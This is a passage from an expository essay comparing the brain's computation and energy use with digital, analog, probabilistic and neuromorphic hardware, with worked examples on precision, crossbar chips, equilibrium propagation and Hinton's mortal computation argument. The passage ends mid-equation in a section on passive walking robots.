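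The prediction must also hold when researchers interfere with the circuit, by silencing certain cells or blocking a receptor, because models that work quite differently inside can fit the same recordings of the undisturbed circuit. A digital sphinx would fail this test, because silencing a neuron in the worm's wiring would not reproduce the effect of doing the same in a fly.

No one has yet run this test on a whole nervous system. Recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm and about 80% in the larval zebrafish, and most are too slow to pick out individual spikes. The most promising animal may be a single zebrafish larva from which researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons, about once a second for two hours, during nine tasks. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome within about a year, which would give researchers both the wiring and the activity of one vertebrate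 brain.

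## Comparing the energy cost of analog and digital computation

Two machines can use very different amounts of energy to perform the same operation, so counting a brain's operations is not enough to determine how much power a digital copy would need. Whether analog or digital hardware uses less energy depends largely on precision, the number of distinguishable levels a signal has above its noise. Analog hardware can use far less energy than digital hardware when a signal needs only a few levels, but it uses far more when the signal needs many.

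### Why a calculation needs more digits than its answer

In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), von Neumann compared the precision of the machines of his day. Electrical analog computers rarely did better than 1 part in 1,000. The best mechanical ones, such as the differential analyser, reached 1 part in 10,000 to 100,000, and he considered 1 part in a million impossible with the technology of the time. A typical digital machine carried twelve decimal digits, or 1 part in a trillion. Adding a thirteenth digit took only about one-twelfth more equipment and slowed the machine by a similar proportion.

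Von Neumann explained that calculations need twelve digits, even though engineers rarely know their data to better than 1 part in 1,000, because errors grow during long calculations. Random errors partly cancel, so 10 billion operations multiply the typical error by only about 100,000, the square root of 10 billion. The greater danger is that later steps amplify earlier errors. If each step enlarges the existing error by 5%, then 425 steps multiply it by a billion, which reduces twelve good digits to three.

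Low precision limits how many steps a computation can chain together. If the error grows by 5% per step, an initial error of 1 part in 1,000 reaches about 10% after 94 steps. With twelve digits of precision, reaching 10% takes 519 steps, and each further digit adds about 47.

Von Neumann estimated that nerves are precise to only two or three digits, because they signal a quantity by how often they fire, typically 50 to 200 times a second. Distinguishing 100 levels requires about 100 pulses, which takes one second at 100 pulses per second. If the pulses came at random, it would require about 10,000, since a random count varies by about its square root. He concluded that the brain must reach its results in fewer successive steps than ordinary mathematics does, and noted that the retina reorganises an image in three successive synapses. The code is imprecise but robust, because losing one pulse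 barely changes a firing rate, whereas one wrong digit can ruin a number.

His conclusion holds for chains that amplify errors. But a circuit can also remove errors as it goes, as when a neuron's threshold turns a noisy voltage into a standard spike. Digital machines can also work at low precision. Von Neumann knew of no computing machine that worked reliably at two or three decimal digits, but modern AI chips reach their highest speeds with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, less than two and a half decimal digits.

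### What one more bit costs

Heat makes every voltage jitter. On a capacitor, a component that stores charge, the jitter has a variance of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. A signal with a range of V volts therefore has about

n = V / √(kT/C)

distinguishable levels. Charging the capacitor takes an energy of CV², which equals n²kT. One more bit of precision doubles n and so quadruples the energy, and b bits cost about 4ᵇ kT.

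A digital adder needs one more stage for each additional bit, so the energy it uses rises in proportion to the number of bits, b. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip, or 0.63 femtojoules per bit. The table compares this with the thermal minimum energy for an analog signal at 37°C.

| Precision | Analog minimum (femtojoules) | Digital addition (femtojoules) |
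|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| 8 bits | 0.28 | 5 |
| 10 bits | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 12 bits | 72 | 7.5 |
| 16 bits | 18,000 | 10 |

In the table, digital computation starts to use less energy than analog between 10 and 11 bits of precision. Real analog circuits need far more energy than the thermal minimum, because their amplifiers draw power and their components never match perfectly, so digital hardware becomes more efficient at a lower precision than in the table. As long as thermal noise sets the limit, the energy analog circuits need will still quadruple with each added bit, however good the components.

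The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar used this kind of comparison to explain the brain's efficiency in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998). His *Analog synthetic biology* (2014) applied it to a yeast cell that adds two numbers, each represented by the amount of a protein. The analog version needs two genes that make the same output protein, whose accumulated amount gives the sum. A 10-bit digital version needs 163 protein signals, each with about 20,000 molecules when it represents a 1.

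Analog addition uses less power than digital addition up to nearly 10 bits of precision, and fewer molecules up to nearly 8. At 10 bits, either method would consume almost all the energy a yeast cell has. Reducing the precision to 4 bits cuts analog power use about 4,000-fold and digital power use only about fivefold, so the analog method then uses hundreds of times less power. The precision at which digital addition becomes more efficient depends on the assumptions, and falls to about 7 bits if a digital 1 needs only 2,000 molecules. Sarpeshkar thinks cells mostly compute at 2 to 5 bits, well below the crossover in either case.

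### Spreading a number over many wires

A brain can get a precise result from imprecise neurons by averaging. Suppose 100 neurons each encode the loudness of a sound with an independent random error of 10%. Their average has an error of 10% / √100 = 1%. This tenfold gain adds 3.3 bits of precision and takes 100 times the energy of one neuron, which matches the factor of four per bit. If the neurons also share an error of 2%, the error of the average never falls below 2%, however many neurons there are.

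Giving each analog unit a different part of a number takes much less energy than averaging many units that each hold the whole number. By the thermal rule, a unit with b bits of precision needs 4ᵇ kT, so 100 units of 4 bits need 25,600 kT, and their average is good to 7.3 bits. Two such units, one for the coarse part of the number and one for the fine part, hold 8 bits and need only 512 kT. Sarpeshkar describes an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers this way with four 4-bit analog units. By the same rule, the four units need about 1,000 kT, while a single 16-bit analog unit would need about 4 billion kT. The units must also pass carries to one another and clean up their signals, as digital circuits do, which takes more energy.

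A digital machine is at one extreme, carrying one bit per wire. But building and maintaining each wire also takes a fixed amount of energy. Suppose this is 100 units, and b bits of precision take another 4ᵇ. The total energy per bit is then 104 units for a wire carrying one bit, about 55 for three bits and about 700 for six. The most efficient design in this example carries about three bits per wire, so it is neither purely analog nor purely digital.

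Sarpeshkar concluded in 1998 that the most efficient machine is an analog-digital hybrid that spreads its information over many wires, each with an optimal signal-to-noise ratio. Engineers can copy this design, and he proposed that it is also an underappreciated reason why the human brain needs only 12 watts. His argument extrapolates from electronics, so it makes a hybrid brain plausible but doesn't measure how much energy the hybrid design saves.

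### Where the brain's power goes

Estimates of the brain's power use range from about 10 watts, von Neumann's figure, to the commonly quoted 20. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites 17.0 watts, based on the glucose the brain burns. Cells turn only part of this energy into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The grey matter of the cortex, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, uses about 3.09 watts of ATP power, and the white matter, which is mainly long connections, uses 1.85 watts.

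Very little of this energy goes into computation in the narrow sense. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP power and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. They count spikes and transmitter release as communication. The ratio depends on that choice, because if random release helps neurons sample from a probability distribution, some of the energy counted as communication also goes into computation.

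Much of the remaining energy keeps the cells ready to work. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) cites an audit in which maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and other brain cells takes 38% of the total and spikes take 13%. If neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the brain has. Thinking hard therefore uses little extra energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), a review by Sharna Jamadar's lab found that a brain busy with a task uses about 5% more energy than one at rest.

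Digital chips also spend most of their energy on communication. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times the energy needed to add them. An analog adder that used no energy would save almost nothing if its inputs still had to be fetched from memory. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, 2026) gives two reasons for the brain's efficiency: its synapses store information where they process it, and it spends energy only where something happens. Neither feature requires analog signals, and a digital chip can have both.

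The brain also saves energy by being slow. Ulmann and colleagues note that doubling a digital processor's speed from 3 to 6 gigahertz typically more than doubles its power consumption, so many slow parts can do the same work using less energy than a few fast ones. Von Neumann had already expected efficient natural machines to be slow and parallel for similar reasons. Anyone who attributes the brain's efficiency to its being analog therefore has to separate the energy saved by analog signals from the energy saved by local memory, sparse activity and slowness.

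### How close the brain comes to the physical limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Twenty watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at this price.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's power for computing and communication is 1.26 times the Landauer limit. The calculation assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and each erases 128 bits, as if neurons did arithmetic to about fifteen decimal digits. This gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, against an estimated 3 watts in use. Synapses seem to handle something closer to 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10 bits each, which would lower the minimum to 0.00003 watts and put the brain's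 3 watts at 100,000 times the limit.

Levy and Calvert find an even larger gap. By their definition of neural computation, a neuron uses about 10⁸ times more energy per bit than an ideal device would. The energy used in individual events is also more consistent with a brain operating well above the physical minimum. Breaking down one ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, 29 times the Landauer limit for one bit, and a spike takes roughly 10⁻¹⁰ joules, more than 30 billion times that limit.

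A chip that uses 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers uses about 200,000 times the Landauer limit per bit, so the limit leaves digital machines a great deal of room to improve. This does not show that the chip is more efficient than a neuron, because a bit of a sum and a bit of neural computation are different quantities.

### Per operation, per answer, per lifetime

Over 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. The largest training runs now draw over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* and *Power demands of frontier AI training*, by the research group Epoch AI. At 100 megawatts, a 100-day run would use 240,000 megawatt-hours, as much as nearly 70,000 brains use in 20 years. Epoch AI expects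 the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). Counting only the brain's energy does leave out the rest of the body. The brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy, so the whole body uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. In early childhood the brain's share is larger, up to half of the body's basic energy needs (Jamadar, 2025). Even the whole body uses less energy in 20 years than a 100-megawatt training run uses in 11 minutes. Altman's comparison works better when many people use the trained model, because copies of it can answer all of them, while each person has to learn separately.

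The comparison is quite different for a single answer. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in 10 seconds, which is about 2.8 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. A brain uses that much in a little over eight minutes. The next table also compares single operations, assuming a chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so that each operation uses 1 picojoule, a trillionth of a joule. The last row spreads the energy for learning over later answers, assuming that a person gives one ten-minute answer after another for 40 working years of 2,000 hours and that the model answers 100 billion queries.

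| Unit of comparison | Brain | AI in 2026 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, if the brain performs 10¹³ a second | 2 picojoules | 1 picojoule | AI, 2 times |
| One operation, if the brain performs 10¹⁷ a second | 0.0002 picojoules | 1 picojoule | brain, 5,000 times |
| One answer that takes a person ten minutes | 3.3 watt-hours | under 2.8 watt-hours | AI |
| Learning, in total | 3.5 megawatt-hours | 240,000 megawatt-hours | brain, about 70,000 times |
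| Learning, per later answer | 7.3 watt-hours | 2.4 watt-hours | AI, 3 times |

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result in some rows again. If the model answers only 10 billion queries before a newer one replaces it, each answer's share of the training energy rises to 24 watt-hours, and the brain uses less energy. If we count only the extra 5% that hard thinking adds to the brain's power use, about 1 watt, a person can think for nearly three hours before using 2.8 watt-hours. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more energy than one chatbot reply. The comparison per answer makes sense only if the two answers are equally good.

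The per-operation rows depend on how many operations a neuron's activity counts as, which nobody can measure directly. In 1958, for example, von Neumann treated one neuron as equivalent to one transistor and calculated that natural components could perform about 10,000 times more actions than artificial ones for the same energy. If a neuron does the work of hundreds of artificial units, his figure was hundreds of times too low.

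Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Eight billion human brains together draw about 160 gigawatts.

### Does the brain's efficiency tie it to living tissue?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that the brain's energy efficiency makes copying it in silicon practically impossible. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description that accounts for all its known abilities can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. "Feasibly" means with resources that people can reasonably expect to have, excluding speculative technology.

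She starts with how physical objects carry information. An arm used as a signal carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and four bits if an observer can distinguish 16 angles. A code that uses more of an object's physical properties carries more information for the same energy, but is harder to transfer to another object. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have favored efficient ones. They would have used whatever properties of living cells were available, including the shapes of proteins and the chemistry of their reactions. A copy made of another material would have to simulate all of this. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence, in which a digital machine approximates the brain's own processes, is not feasible.

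The step about information is sound at low precision, where Sarpeshkar's results support it. But his results compare analog with digital machines, and Chirimuuta accepts that most analog computers are practically medium independent too. For example, a plastic disc can replace the metal one in a mechanical integrator. Efficient analog coding therefore doesn't by itself tie a system to living cells. Sarpeshkar's work also shows that some functions can transfer between living and electronic materials. Current in some transistors and molecules in chemical reactions follow similar exponential laws, and circuits in living *E. coli* bacteria, modelled on electronic ones, compute logarithms and square-root-like functions with fewer than three genetic parts. An earlier digital square-root circuit made of DNA needed 130 parts for two bits of precision. The *E. coli* circuits transfer only single functions,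 not everything a cell can do.

A copy may also not need all the information a physical system could carry. The 100 neurons that encode a loudness have many voltages and chemical states, but if later circuits use only their average, one 7-bit number can replace them. It is an empirical question whether the brain's chemistry carries much information that later circuits use, as Chirimuuta recognises when she treats medium dependence as a matter of degree. Evolutionary pressure to save resources makes waste less likely, but she does not claim that brains use their resources optimally.

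She also says that somebody still has to estimate how much computation the chemical detail would take. A rough estimate can use the earlier example of 100 chemical quantities per synapse, which takes 10¹⁷ operations a second with slow updates and 10²⁰ with updates every millisecond. At 1 picojoule per operation, the power is 100 kilowatts or 100 megawatts. If every operation also needs a memory fetch at 1.3 nanojoules, the power rises to 130 megawatts or 130 gigawatts. The first three figures are at most roughly what companies already supply to a single training run, but 130 gigawatts exceeds the power of all the world's AI computing.

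If Chirimuuta is right that the brain depends on its chemistry, copying it in silicon would take between 5,000 and several billion times the brain's own power on these assumptions. That doesn't show that silicon cannot perform the computation. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* similarly argues that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely on present-day chips but not impossible in principle. The estimate also doesn't apply to a machine that performs the same tasks by other means. Chirimuuta explicitly leaves open the possibility that artificial networks have, or will have, an alien kind of intelligence.

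The energy used per operation also depends on the hardware. A leading graphics card used about 40 picojoules per operation in 2016, compared with roughly 1 picojoule on the assumptions above. Part of that fall comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which works because many useful calculations, like many of the brain's, do not need much precision.

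## Building analog and probabilistic chips

To save the energy used to move numbers between memory and processor, engineers have built memory that does arithmetic on the numbers it stores. Their main design uses resistors to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in an artificial neural network. Other chips imitate the brain's spikes or use noise to draw random samples. Published gains over digital hardware can be very large, but they often come from factors such as local memory or comparison with a slow digital program, rather than from the brain-like feature.

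### Multiplying with resistors

A crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The resistors are often memristors, which change resistance in response to a voltage pulse and keep the new value without power. The current through each resistor equals its conductance (the inverse of its resistance) times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and the currents flowing into a wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). The grid therefore multiplies a matrix of conductances by a list of voltages.

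Suppose the matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input x is (0.1, 0.2). An engineer sets the four conductances to 2, 1, 1 and 3 microsiemens and applies 0.1 volts to the first horizontal wire and 0.2 volts to the second. The first vertical wire collects 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 microamps, and the second collects 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the currents are the product Ax. A grid of 256 by 256 wires does 65,536 multiplications at once. *Noise-Adaptive Analog-Digital Preconditioning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one set of converters turns digital inputs into voltages and another turns the output currents back into digital numbers.

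With feedback, the crossbar can also solve Ax = b for an unknown x. Ulmann and colleagues describe a circuit in which an amplifier on each row responds to any difference between the crossbar's current and a current representing b, and feeds its output voltage back into the columns. The voltages change until the two currents cancel, and at that point the voltages are the solution. For b = (0.4, 0.7), they settle at 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The standard digital method needs about 11 million operations for 256 equations, and eight times as many for 512. Ulmann and colleagues say the circuit takes the same time however many equations there are, although engineers have to split a large matrix into blocks because practical crossbars are small.

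### Faulty resistors and expensive converters

Resistors never take exactly the values engineers intend. One meant to have a conductance of 2 might end up at 2.04 and stay there, which is a programming error. Read noise then adds a new random error at each use. If the programming error is 2% and the read noise is 3%, a single reading is off by about 3.6%. Averaging 100 readings removes nearly all the read noise but leaves the 2% programming error. Storing the matrix on four separate crossbars and averaging 25 readings from each reduces the total error to about 1%, but takes four times the hardware.

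Solving equations can magnify these errors greatly. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and let b be (2, 2.01), so the solution is (1, 1). If the resistor representing 1.01 ends up at 1.02, an error of about 1%, the circuit settles at (1.5, 0.5), and each component of the answer is off by 50%.

Conductances also drift after programming, so a network can gradually lose accuracy. Rewriting the resistors corrects the drift but takes energy and wears them out. A resistor that survives a million writes would last about 28 hours if a training program updated it ten times a second. The updates are also imprecise, because pulses that raise the conductance and pulses that lower it change it by different amounts.

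Converting a crossbar's results to digital form can take more energy than the multiplication. Engineers call this problem the ADC wall, after the analog-to-digital converter. Suppose a crossbar uses 0.001 picojoules per multiplication and 2 picojoules to convert each output, while a digital chip uses 0.1 picojoules per multiplication. A 256 by 256 crossbar then needs about 66 picojoules for the arithmetic and 512 for the conversions. This is still far less than the 6,500 or so picojoules the digital chip needs, but improving the resistors could cut the crossbar's total by at most 11%. A 16 by 16 crossbar uses more energy than the digital chip, because its conversions alone take 32 picojoules and the digital chip needs only 26 for the same calculation.

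In a larger crossbar, each analog-to-digital conversion covers more multiplications. But each wire also adds up more currents, and distinguishing the possible sums takes a more precise converter, which uses more energy. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the ideal solution would keep signals analog until the network's final output, but errors would then pass uncorrected from layer to layer.

### Getting precise answers from imprecise parts

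Bit slicing splits each number among several resistors, much as Sarpeshkar's adder splits numbers among 4-bit units. For example, 183 is 11 × 16 + 7, so one crossbar stores the 11 and another the 7. A digital circuit multiplies the first crossbar's output by 16 and adds the second's. Each resistor needs only 16 distinguishable levels, but the chip needs twice as many resistors and conversions.

Iterative refinement uses a precise multiplication to correct the answer from an imprecise solver. In the earlier problem, whose solution is (0.1, 0.2), suppose the resistors meant to be 2 and 3 are actually 2.1 and 2.9.

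1. The analog circuit gives (0.0904, 0.2102), with errors of about 10% and 5%.
2. A digital processor multiplies this answer by the correct matrix and subtracts the result from b. The difference is (0.0090, −0.0210).
3. The same faulty circuit solves the equations again with this difference in place of b, and the processor adds the result to the first answer. The sum is (0.0997, 0.1998).

The errors are now about 0.3% and 0.1%, and a third round reduces both to below 0.03%. *Continuous-time nonlinear closed-loop in-memory computing for high-accuracy massive MIMO detection* (2026) presents a decoder based on this method for radio receivers with many antennas. With 5-bit resistors that varied by 2%, refinement brought decoding close to ideal. Only the precise multiplication limits the final accuracy, and the analog solver determines how many rounds are needed.

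Refinement fails if the solver is too inaccurate. In the example where a 1% error ruined the answer, each round only halves the remaining error. If the last resistor were 1.004 instead of 1.02, each round would make the error 1.5 times larger. The precise multiplication is usually digital, so the analog part saves energy only by reducing the number of rounds.

Another remedy for neural networks is to train them, or at least finish training them, on the chip that will run them. If one resistor is stuck at the wrong value, training can adjust others to compensate. Ulmann and colleagues note that a network trained in software loses accuracy when engineers copy its weights onto analog hardware, so each chip needs its own tuning, and more as it drifts.

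### Training a circuit by letting it settle twice

Backpropagation, the usual training method, is poorly suited to analog chips. It runs the network forward, compares the output with the target, and sends the error backwards through the same weights to find how much each one contributed. A digital computer can do this exactly because it can read its own weights. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) explains that an analog chip typically needs a different circuit configuration for the backward pass. Small mismatches then accumulate as the error passes back through the layers. If each layer preserved 95% of the correct signal, about 36% would remain after 20 layers. The chip could calculate the backward signals digitally, but that requires analog-digital converters between all the layers.

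Equilibrium propagation avoids the backward pass by using the same circuit twice. A network of resistors settles into the state that minimises the power it dissipates. Training lets it settle once with its outputs free and once with a weak current that pushes the outputs towards their targets. Each conductance then changes by an amount proportional to

Δg = [(free voltage drop)² − (nudged voltage drop)²] / 2β,

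where β is the strength of the push. The two voltage drops are those across the resistor itself, so the update uses only local measurements.

Two resistors are enough to show the method. The first connects a 1-volt input to the output wire, and the second connects the output wire to ground. Both have a conductance of 1, so the output settles at 0.5 volts. Suppose the target is 0.6 volts. With β = 0.1, the push raises the output to 0.5048 volts. The drop across the first resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.4952 volts, so its conductance should rise by 0.0237. The drop across the second rises to 0.5048 volts, so its conductance should fall by 0.0239. These changes move the output from 0.5 to 0.512 volts. Calculus gives an exact rise of 0.025 for the first conductance and an equal fall for the second, and the method approaches these values as β shrinks.

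Nobody needs to know how the resistors deviate from their design, because the same flawed circuit produces both measurements. But the measurements must be precise enough to detect small differences. In the example, the voltage drop changes by only 1%, so 1% read noise would hide the change. A push ten times stronger changes the voltage drop by about 7%, but the updates come out at 0.016 and 0.017, about a third too small. The chip must also write the updates to resistors that wear out.

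Much of the evidence for equilibrium propagation comes from software. In *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026), Lin, Desai and colleagues generalised the method and tested their algorithm in simulations of resistor networks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) applied the method to a standard collection of more than a million photographs. A physical chip that learned a task of that size would be much better evidence that the method can replace backpropagation in hardware.

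### Chips that spike

Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits copy features of neurons, save energy by staying idle most of the time. The SpiNNaker supercomputer, built at the University of Manchester, does this with ordinary digital processors. Oliver Rhodes's team there puts the processors to sleep until spikes arrive and keeps data close to where the machine uses it (Scallan, 2026, interview with Rhodes in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*).

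A more recent chip imitates the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, by ignoring routine signals and responding to unexpected ones. According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, in simulations using heart recordings it detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat and twice as fast as conventional AI. Accuracy is a weak measure for rare events, since a device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate if one beat in 100 were irregular. The headline's figure of 10,000 times fewer calculations doesn't measure energy use, and it means little unless we know how efficient the conventional program was.

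### Chips that sample

Probabilistic chips use p-bits, units that switch randomly between two states, +1 and −1. A p-bit calculates a weighted sum I of its neighbours' states and becomes +1 with probability (1 + tanh I)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The probability is 50% if I is 0 and 88% if I is 1. Once the switching settles into a steady pattern, each combination of states occurs with a particular probability, much as in Buesing's model neurons.

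Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, connected 18 reprogrammable digital chips, called FPGAs, into a machine that makes a trillion p-bit updates a second. They tested it on spin glasses, grids of two-state units in which each neighbouring pair is constrained either to match or to differ, and the task is to find an arrangement that violates as few constraints as possible. The machine needed about as many rounds of updates as a program on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada graphics card to reach answers of a given quality. Aadit and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to differences in random number generation and arithmetic precision. A smaller version with six FPGAs drew 150 to 180 watts and made up to 2.5 trillion updates a second, or about 60 to 70 picojoules per update at full speed.

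The machine is entirely digital, including the way it generates random numbers. Engineers can enlarge it by adding chips, because each chip keeps its weights beside the circuits that use them and only one bit per p-bit has to pass between chips. When Aadit and colleagues tripled the clock speed, some of the information from neighbouring chips was out of date, but the machine reached a rough solution 2.8 times faster and a better one 2.2 times faster. They estimate that this advantage disappears for very good solutions.

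Much larger speed-ups can come from a weak baseline. Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, built a sampler on an FPGA whose units take any value in a range instead of just two. One test was to find the two factors of 4,891, which are 67 and 73. They report a speed-up of about 33,000 over a standard formulation with two-state units, which ran in software. Their own figures show where it comes from:

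| Method | Processor | Approximate time to find the factors |
|---|---|---|
| 133 two-state units | ordinary processor | 3.2 seconds |
| 2 continuous units | ordinary processor | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 2 continuous units | FPGA | 0.096 milliseconds |

The better formulation gives a speed-up of about 3,000, which any laptop could get, and the FPGA accounts for the other factor of 11. When Chao and colleagues gradually lowered the randomness during the search, the FPGA was only 1.22 times faster than the ordinary processor. A specialised program was faster than their sampler on the ordinary processor. Dividing 4,891 by successive primes finds 67 on the 19th try, which takes a laptop well under a microsecond, so the task is a useful demonstration but not evidence that anyone should factor numbers this way.

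*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) reports an even larger ratio. It estimates that one step of a design task would use 0.5 microjoules on Z1, a p-bit chip, and 195 millijoules on an Nvidia H100 graphics card, or 390,000 times as much. The H100 figure is a measured running time multiplied by the card's rated power, whereas the Z1 figure is a projection that leaves out the energy for reading the answer and for idling. The Z1 would also take 7.5 milliseconds, 15 times as long as the H100. If the rest of its system drew just 1 watt during that time, it would use 7.5 millijoules, and the ratio would fall to 26. The task is so small that the graphics card spends most of its time starting the job, so a larger task might reduce the ratio further.

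*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) uses a more careful baseline. The researchers had an Nvidia A100 generate random numbers as fast as it could, with no memory traffic, and measured its power with on-board sensors. It produced about a trillion numbers a second at 280 watts, or 280 picojoules each. The researchers also list an FPGA with 100,000 p-bits, a 150-megahertz clock and 25 watts of board power, which comes to about 1.7 picojoules per random decision if every p-bit updates once per cycle. That is about 170 times less, but a random decision is simpler than the 32-bit number the A100 generates. The ratio also covers only random number generation, so an application that spends half its energy on that could at most halve its total energy use.

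Thermodynamic chips go further and use natural fluctuations to calculate. If a circuit's voltages fluctuate around a state of minimum energy, and the matrix A describes how steeply the energy rises around that state, then the voltages' variances and covariances are proportional to the inverse of A. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the two voltages would have variances of 0.6 and 0.4 and a covariance of −0.2 in suitable units, which are the entries of the inverse. Reading the inverse off the fluctuations takes time, because estimating a variance to within 1% needs about 20,000 independent samples. Chao and colleagues also point out that the physics of such a circuit restricts which distributions it can sample.

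Light could make sampling much faster. *Ultrafast neural sampling with spiking nanolasers* (Boikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes networks of tiny lasers that emit pulses much as neurons emit spikes. The work is theoretical, and the gains in speed and power are estimates.

### Hinton's argument about mortality

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that even an efficient analog machine would have a disadvantage in learning. If a chip learns to exploit the peculiarities of its own components, its weights are useless on any other chip. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. In return, the chip can use very little power and doesn't need precise manufacturing. A new analog machine can learn by imitating a trained one's outputs, but Hinton considers this slow, as education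 is for people.

Digital copies of a network can directly pool what they learn. Each copy reads different data and works out how its weights should change. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average. In a day, 10,000 copies get through as much data as one copy would in 27 years.

Copies of a digital model can share information far faster than people can by speaking. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. At one sentence every five seconds, speech carries roughly 20 bits a second. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Sending that many bits would take 2.5 seconds over a link that carries 400 billion bits a second, and about 1,600 years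 by speech. The Hobart summary uses a more cautious billion bits per exchange, which is still ten million times as many as in a sentence.

Hinton concludes that large digital systems probably gain knowledge much more effectively than brains do. This plausibly explains why chatbots know about far more subjects than any person does, even though he estimates that they have about 1% as many connections as a brain. If he is right, being digital rather than analog gives machines one important advantage over brains.

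But a trillion bits of weight changes contain much less than a trillion bits of new knowledge. Copies that read similar text make similar changes, and much of the rest is random error from the particular examples each copy saw. Averaging 10,000 copies reduces that error 100-fold, so they don't learn 10,000 times as much as one copy.

Part of the brain's disadvantage comes from differences in wiring rather than from analog signals. Averaging weights across copies of a network works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. Suppose one network's first unit detects cats and its second detects wind, while another network has learned the same detectors in the opposite order. Averaging their weights produces two units that each mix the two detectors. People's brains differ in their wiring far more than this, so two people could not average their synapses even if a scanner could read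 every one perfectly.

Analog chips needn't share what they learn as slowly as people do through speech. If an older chip sent a younger one 1,000 probabilities, at 4 bits each, for each of 1,000 examples a second, the younger chip would receive 4 million bits a second, 200,000 times as much as speech carries. Mortality is a matter of degree, because engineers can copy weights to a new analog chip and then tune them, which should take much less work than training from scratch. A digital chip can also store its weights beside its circuits, as Aadit and colleagues' machine does, and get some of the energy savings without becoming mortal.

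How much a learner gets from each example matters, as well as how many examples it sees. A person who listened to speech for eight hours a day would hear about 40 million sentences in 20 years, a tiny fraction of the text that large language models train on. Digital copies can learn from more data than any person could by pooling what they learn, but pooling doesn't make them better at learning from a few examples.

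## Measuring how much computing the body does

A body's shape and mechanics can do part of a control or processing task, a contribution researchers call morphological computation. For example, legs of the right shape can walk down a ramp with no motor or computer. Measuring this contribution requires comparing performance with and without the body's help. Some of that help may not be computation in any useful sense.

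### Legs that walk without a controller

Toys that walk down ramps go back at least to 1888. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, describe such a walker as rigid parts joined by free hinges. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer began developing versions with knees, whose gait looks strikingly human from the side. The free leg swings forward like a pendulum, and its foot lands in time to catch the body. Gravity supplies the energy, and the walker loses most of it when its feet hit the ground.

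These collisions also help to keep the walk steady. The simplest model is a wheel without a rim, rolling down a slope on the tips of its spokes. If ωₙ is its turning speed just after the n-th spoke lands, then

ωₙ₊₁² = cos²(2α) × (ωₙ² + 4(g/l) sin α sin γ),

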